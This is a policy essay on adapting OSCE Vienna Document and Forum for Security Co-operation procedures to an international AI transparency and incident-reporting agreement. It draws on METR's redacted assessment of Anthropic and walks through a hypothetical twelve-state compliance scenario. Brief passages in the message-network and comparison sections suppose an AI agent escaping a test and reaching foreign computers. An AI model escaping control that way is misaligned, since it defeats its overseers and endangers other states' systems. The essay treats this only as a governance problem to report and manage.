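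More recent proposals focus on the United States and China. Ahead of the Beijing summit, *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from CNAS, the Washington think tank that also published Horowitz and Scharre's paper, argued that the two countries could agree on measures to prevent accidents without putting unrealistic limits on military innovation. It also noted that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons had taken a year of "grinding diplomacy", although it contained a single principle that neither side found hard to accept. At that pace, agreeing on a list of reportable incidents could take a long time.

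### What the OSCE has done on AI

The OSCE has dealt with AI mainly as a matter for police and the media. Its annual meeting of police experts discussed AI in 2019. From 2020, its Representative on Freedom of the Media ran a project on how online platforms' algorithms affect free expression, which led to a policy manual in 2022. None of the Forum's decisions up to 2022 concerns AI. The closest thing to a military precedent is the Forum's decision to let states send messages about cyber incidents over the Communications Network.

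In September 2026 the OSCE's Economic and Environmental Forum, a yearly series of meetings unconnected to the Forum for Security Co-operation, took up "anticipating technologies and science-based diplomacy". It met first in Vienna and then in Prague (OSCE, 2026). The OSCE described the Vienna meeting as a place to share best practices and talk with business, academics and civil society, but did not name any particular technology.

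The OSCE's membership is also poorly suited to AI agreements. The United States, Britain and France take part, but China does not. Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, and South Korea, which co-founded the REAIM summits, are Asian Partners for Co-operation, a looser status that China also lacks.

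## Which of the Forum's rules would suit an AI transparency agreement?

An AI transparency agreement could borrow the Forum's message network, its automatic rotation of the chair and its politically binding form with few changes. The yearly review is too slow for AI, and a rule that every state must agree to every amendment would soon leave the agreement out of date. States would also have to work out how to report facts that could help a competitor, a problem the Forum has faced only in a mild form.

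From 2019 to 2021, the Forum and the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly discussed military uses of AI, including whether to update the Vienna Document to cover them, according to Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Miotto, who works at the Conflict Prevention Centre, thinks an update is unlikely soon and suggests that states inside and outside the OSCE region voluntarily adopt similar measures.

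### What a state would count

Tanks are easy to report, but nobody has agreed on a comparable unit for AI. The CFE treaty defined a battle tank by its weight and the calibre of its gun, and a visiting officer can count the tanks at a barracks in a morning.

METR ran into this problem in autumn 2026, when it estimated how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Its main answer was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate from benchmark scores ranged from hardly any change (1.1 times the earlier rate) to almost triple (2.9 times), depending on how METR did the analysis. Two governments could study the same company honestly and publish figures that far apart.

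Simpler counts can mislead too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

The best unit is probably the computing power used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations, because it depends on physical chips and data centres. Miotto recommends a similar shift in focus for military AI, from software to equipment, budgets and doctrine. If a state sends drones with AI navigation to its border, the neighbours may care more about why the drones are there than how well the software works.

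Such reports would show the size of an effort but not its results. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that models would keep improving even under a fixed limit on computing power, because developers would still find better data and algorithms.

The Forum's rules do not help a government get information from private companies. A defence ministry can count its own tanks, but companies, often foreign ones, hold most of the facts about advanced AI. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. The UK's AI Security Institute relies on their voluntary co-operation, so it may not see a model before release or hear about an incident. A British government that promised to report AI incidents to other states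 would first need a law requiring companies to report them to the government.

### Facts that would help a rival

Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for its assessment. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. The data included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published text.

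METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted the text and whether findings depended on the missing parts. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

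A company that learns how a competitor trains its AI models may save months of work. The Vienna Document mostly avoids this problem, even though armies have secrets too, because learning that a neighbour's brigade has 90 tanks does not give a state any more tanks of its own. Governments would have another reason to stay silent about military AI because, as Miotto notes, admitting a system's limits could show an adversary where it is weak.

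The assessment was still useful to people who could not see the evidence, because a reviewer with full access could correct the public impression without revealing the methods. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the same report called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

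British MPs wanted more than this, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the evidence, but not to withhold it from a committee that would treat it as confidential, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

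Under the Vienna Document, each state sends the same data to all the others. When Russia feared that its data would reach Prague and Kyiv, it could only send everything or nothing. An AI agreement could instead give all states the conclusions and show the evidence only to a few agreed reviewers, who would have to list what they left out.

Choosing the reviewers would be the hard part. METR is a Californian non-profit, and the Chinese government has no obvious reason to trust it with a Chinese company's records or to trust its verdict on an American company.

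### Consensus for the text, but not for every update

Consensus is a sensible way to adopt an AI agreement because so few countries have the most advanced models. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, which are the next most advanced. A majority of smaller states could adopt reporting rules, but could not make the United States or China follow them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sketches a possible scenario, not a recommendation, in which the United States and China begin with a joint declaration and early transparency measures, and other states join only later. Between two governments, consensus is the only workable rule. It becomes a problem as the group grows, because each new state gets a veto, even if it has no large data centre and nothing to report.

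The Forum's schedule for amendments would be too slow for an AI agreement. The Forum is supposed to reissue the Vienna Document every five years, and it has missed the last two reissues. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and its Mythos model two months after that. At roughly that pace, a company would release some 24 models between scheduled reissues.

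The VD PLUS procedure is worth copying in part because it lets states change a single paragraph without reopening the rest of the Vienna Document. But each change still needs every state's consent. An AI agreement should probably require consensus to change its purpose and main duties, and put its technical definitions and thresholds in an annex that is easier to change.

### The chair and the weekly meeting

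Automatic rotation of the chair would suit an AI transparency agreement almost unchanged. The two leading powers are rivals, and neither would be likely to accept a chair that the other had sponsored. In a group of twelve states with three terms a year, each state would chair every four years, compared with about every 19 years in the Forum. A delegation might therefore still include someone with experience from its previous term.

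Rotating the chair has two drawbacks. A small country may have few officials who understand AI, so the chair would need expert co-ordinators like those in the Forum. A state that had stopped reporting would also get its turn. The founders could prevent this with a rule that skips any state that has filed no report by the deadline, so that no meeting would have to decide whether the state deserved the chair.

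A standing meeting would help governments keep up with new models, but a weekly one seems excessive. The Forum can meet so often because its delegates already live in Vienna and many of them also serve on the Permanent Council. The people who can explain a training run work for companies and government testing institutes, and few of them will move abroad for meetings made up of prepared statements. A monthly meeting, with a right to call another at two days' notice, would probably be enough. It should have a fixed date and a standing agenda, since the Forum's plenaries have continued more reliably during the war in Ukraine than the meetings that need a new decision each year.

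### A shared message network

The network is the Forum arrangement most clearly useful for an AI agreement. An AI agent that escapes from a test can reach computers in another country within minutes, and that country's government will want to know whether it is facing an attack or an accident. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for incidents but have not published a format for the messages.

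The Forum's decision of November 2022 on yearly military data shows how much detail a reporting system needs. It fixed the date for which the figures had to be valid, the deadline and the choice of languages, and required states to attach each report to a particular type of notice. An AI incident form would need entries for the developer, the time, the kind of system, whether it is still running and whether it has reached computers abroad. Most of this would not help a competitor, because it describes what a system did and not how the developer trained it.

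The OSCE's cyber measures may be an even closer model, because the operators of power grids and hospitals, like AI companies, often know about an incident before the government does. When the OSCE introduced the measures, it asked each state to compile its information into a single yearly submission, in English or with an English translation. The cyber measures are voluntary, but an AI agreement would do better to make notice of serious incidents a firm commitment, even if everything else stayed voluntary.

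### A yearly review without findings

A yearly report on AI would often be out of date by the time anyone discussed it. If a company finished training a model in February and its government reported it the next January, the company might by then have released several newer ones. The Vienna Document's rule on military exercises would suit AI better, because it has states give notice before an exercise starts. Governments could give notice of a very large training run before it starts and use the yearly report only as a summary.

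Peer review would still be useful, especially at first, when states would be unsure what they had to report. Suppose a company trains a model and then uses just as much computing power to improve it. One government might report this as one run and another as two. Officials could settle this by comparing their reports, without accusing anyone.

Questions alone achieve less when a state does not report. At a Forum review meeting in the early 2000s, participants noted that four states had sent no data for 2001, despite reminders, and had given no explanation. They then discussed how to improve the reminders, according to the OSCE. The Forum then revised the procedure in July 2002 and listed the yearly deadlines in the annex to the OSCE's *Forum for Security Co-operation Decision No. 10/02*.

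Reviewers under an AI agreement should therefore be able to rule at least on whether a report is complete. Governments might accept this because it is a much smaller power than judging whether a model is dangerous. But someone outside the reporting government would have to see enough evidence to know what was missing.

### Political form, with a way out

AI develops quickly, which favours a political agreement because it can take effect the day after states adopt it. Making the agreement legally binding would also add little if nobody could enforce it. Finke assumes that great powers would comply with an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations, and the Vienna Document works the same way.

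Treaties do not guarantee punctual reports either. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, new national plans were due in February 2025, but by September only 57 of the 194 parties (29%) had submitted one, as Finke notes. By comparison, 88% of OSCE states sent their military data for 2023. A climate plan is far harder to write than a list of military equipment, so the comparison proves little about legal form, but it does suggest that a report's difficulty matters more than its legal status.

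The main argument for giving an AI transparency agreement some legal force is that ministers usually need legislation to make companies disclose anything. A politically binding agreement could commit each government to pass such legislation, but a government without a parliamentary majority might be unable to do so.

The founders should include rules for exit and suspension, which the Vienna Document lacks. For an agreement that limits AI development, Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This period is based on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far, which took about four months. If an outside country started to catch up, the parties would have time to respond. Of 86 agreements in an earlier study, 28% had a notice period of four months or less.

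The reasoning for requiring notice of withdrawal is different for a transparency agreement, because a state that leaves only stops reporting and does not free itself from any limit. Notice would still give the other states time to ask why it is leaving and to look for other sources of information.

The more urgent gap is in the rules on suspension. Czechia, Ukraine and Russia each decided for themselves whom to stop informing and for how long. An AI agreement could let a state suspend its reports to one other state, provided it gave its reasons to all the parties, kept reporting to the rest and renewed the decision every three months. If it did not renew the decision, the reports would resume.

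### An invented example: twelve states and an old threshold

Imagine twelve states promise to report every January on each training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Two years later, one of them, Arvia, blames another, Belmora, for a cyberattack and stops sending Belmora its reports. Belmora then withholds its report from everyone, saying that its data would otherwise reach Arvia through the other states.

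Each state should send eleven reports, which makes 132 in all. Arvia has withheld one and Belmora eleven, so 9% are missing. But if Belmora's companies carried out 15 of that year's 50 reportable runs, its missing reports leave the other states without information on 30% of the activity they wanted to follow.

Meanwhile the threshold has become too high. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. After two years, a developer would need only a ninth as much, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, to match a model that was just large enough to report at the start, and would not have to report the new model.

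**(a)** Under the Forum's rules, the chair reminds Belmora that its report is late, and Belmora blames Arvia. A proposal to lower the threshold fails because Belmora will not discuss it until Arvia resumes its reports. Belmora can also block the date or agenda of the next review. But Belmora keeps its seat and can end the dispute by sending one message. Meanwhile, the remaining states keep exchanging reports among themselves.

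Under option **(b)**, the founders adopt the text by consensus, including a formula that updates the threshold automatically. A small secretariat applies the formula every six months, and the new figure takes effect after 60 days unless at least four states object together. The first update lowers the threshold to about 5.8 × 10²⁵. Belmora finds only one ally, so it cannot block later updates. Reminders go out on fixed days, and the review opens on a fixed date with a standing agenda.

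But Belmora's report is still missing, and Belmora may ignore the new threshold too. Some governments would also refuse to join an agreement whose duties could grow without their consent. The 1974 convention on safety at sea offers a precedent. Most of its technical amendments take effect unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant shipping. An AI agreement could count computing power instead of shipping. But the United States probably has more than half of the world's AI computing power, so if half were enough to block an amendment, it could block one alone.

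**(c) A treaty with majority amendment.** Eight of the twelve states vote to lower the threshold, and the change binds Belmora too. Belmora's refusal to report is a breach of law, and so is Arvia's unless Arvia can justify it as a proportionate response to the cyberattack. Both states have to defend their conduct in legal terms.

A treaty would be slower to take effect. The CFE treaty took two years to come fully into force. If ratification took as long here, the original threshold would already be nine times too high when the treaty took effect. Belmora could also withdraw after losing the vote, and a leading AI power might never join a treaty that let others outvote it.

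| | (a) Forum's rules | (b) Automatic updates | (c) Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belmora's report | Missing; the chair sends reminders | Missing; reminders go out automatically | Missing, and a breach of law |
| Threshold after two years | Still 10²⁶ | About 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Lower, if eight states vote for it |
| Next review | Needs the consent of all twelve | Takes place on the fixed date | Takes place as the treaty provides |
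| Main gain | Easy to join and to return to | Rules keep up with technology | Clear duties and remedies |
| Main risk | One state freezes the rules | States refuse to accept future changes in advance | Slow start; outvoted states leave |

The second version looks best for these twelve states because it solves the problem that a procedure can solve. None of the three versions would secure Belmora's report, which depends on its quarrel with Arvia.

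### Where the comparison is weakest

The most serious objection to applying these rules to AI is that nobody can see what a model can do by walking through a data centre. Officers could check the Vienna Document's yearly figures through inspections and evaluation visits, and without those checks the figures would have been unverified claims.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that many verification methods appear feasible but are at an early stage, and often exist only as ideas. New training methods, or training spread over many sites, could make verification much harder. METR's work with Anthropic suggests another approach, in which outsiders spend weeks inside a company with access to its records. This worked because Anthropic agreed to it, and a government that wanted to hide something would not agree.

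This objection rules out copying the whole Vienna Document. It applies less to incident notices, requests for explanation and contact points, which are useful even when nobody can inspect. The Forum's own Global Exchange does not include inspections.

Critics can also say that the Forum's states had a military balance to stabilise, while AI companies and their governments are in a race. In 1990 both alliances had something to gain from showing that they were not about to attack, but a country that is ahead in AI gains much less from showing how far ahead it is.

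The OSCE describes the Vienna Document's aim as early warning rather than limits on where states kept their forces, so balance was never its main concern. AI poses similar dangers. For example, an escaped agent could be mistaken for a deliberate cyberattack. This is a good argument for exchanging information about incidents, but a much weaker one for exchanging information about capabilities, because the leading country may see secrecy as its best protection.

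The Forum's record in war is poor, although its measures did not fail at once. The encyclopedia article *Vienna Document* reports that by October 2014, several months into the fighting in eastern Ukraine, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits in Ukraine and 11 states had taken part in five visits in Russia. But inspectors could not work in the areas outside the Ukrainian government's control, where other states most needed to know what was happening.

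Confidence measures are meant for the time before a war, so it is a little unfair to judge them by what happens after one begins. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that it may be too early for arms control on AI, partly because the technology changes faster than governments negotiate, and recommends confidence measures in the meantime. The main lesson for AI is that states would have to agree on these measures while they are still willing to answer one another's questions.

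### The nuclear agency and the incidents-at-sea talks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has most of what the Forum lacks. It employs its own inspectors, and its board can decide by vote that a state has broken its commitments, as it did over Iran in 2005. It also has a unit of measurement, since inspectors can weigh plutonium.

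*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building a similar agency for AI in stages. It would begin by testing advanced models, then develop the existing network of government institutes, and only later try inspecting data centres. That order makes sense because inspectors would first need to know what to measure. Finke suggests that states accepted nuclear inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. Governments do not yet seem to feel that way about AI, or not strongly enough to let foreign inspectors into their leading companies.

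The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was much more modest. American and Soviet naval officers met every year to review the incidents between their ships and aircraft. Because there were only two parties, no third state could block a change, and the two countries added a protocol on non-military ships after just one year. The agreement renewed itself every three years, and either side could leave with six months' notice.

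This seems the better starting point for the new channel between Washington and Beijing. Engineers and officials could meet once or twice a year to review the incidents each side had reported and adjust the reporting form. The two navies had an advantage because both crews usually saw the same near-collision. With AI, one side may not know about an incident until the other reports it. The countries whose computers an agent passed through would also be absent from the meetings.
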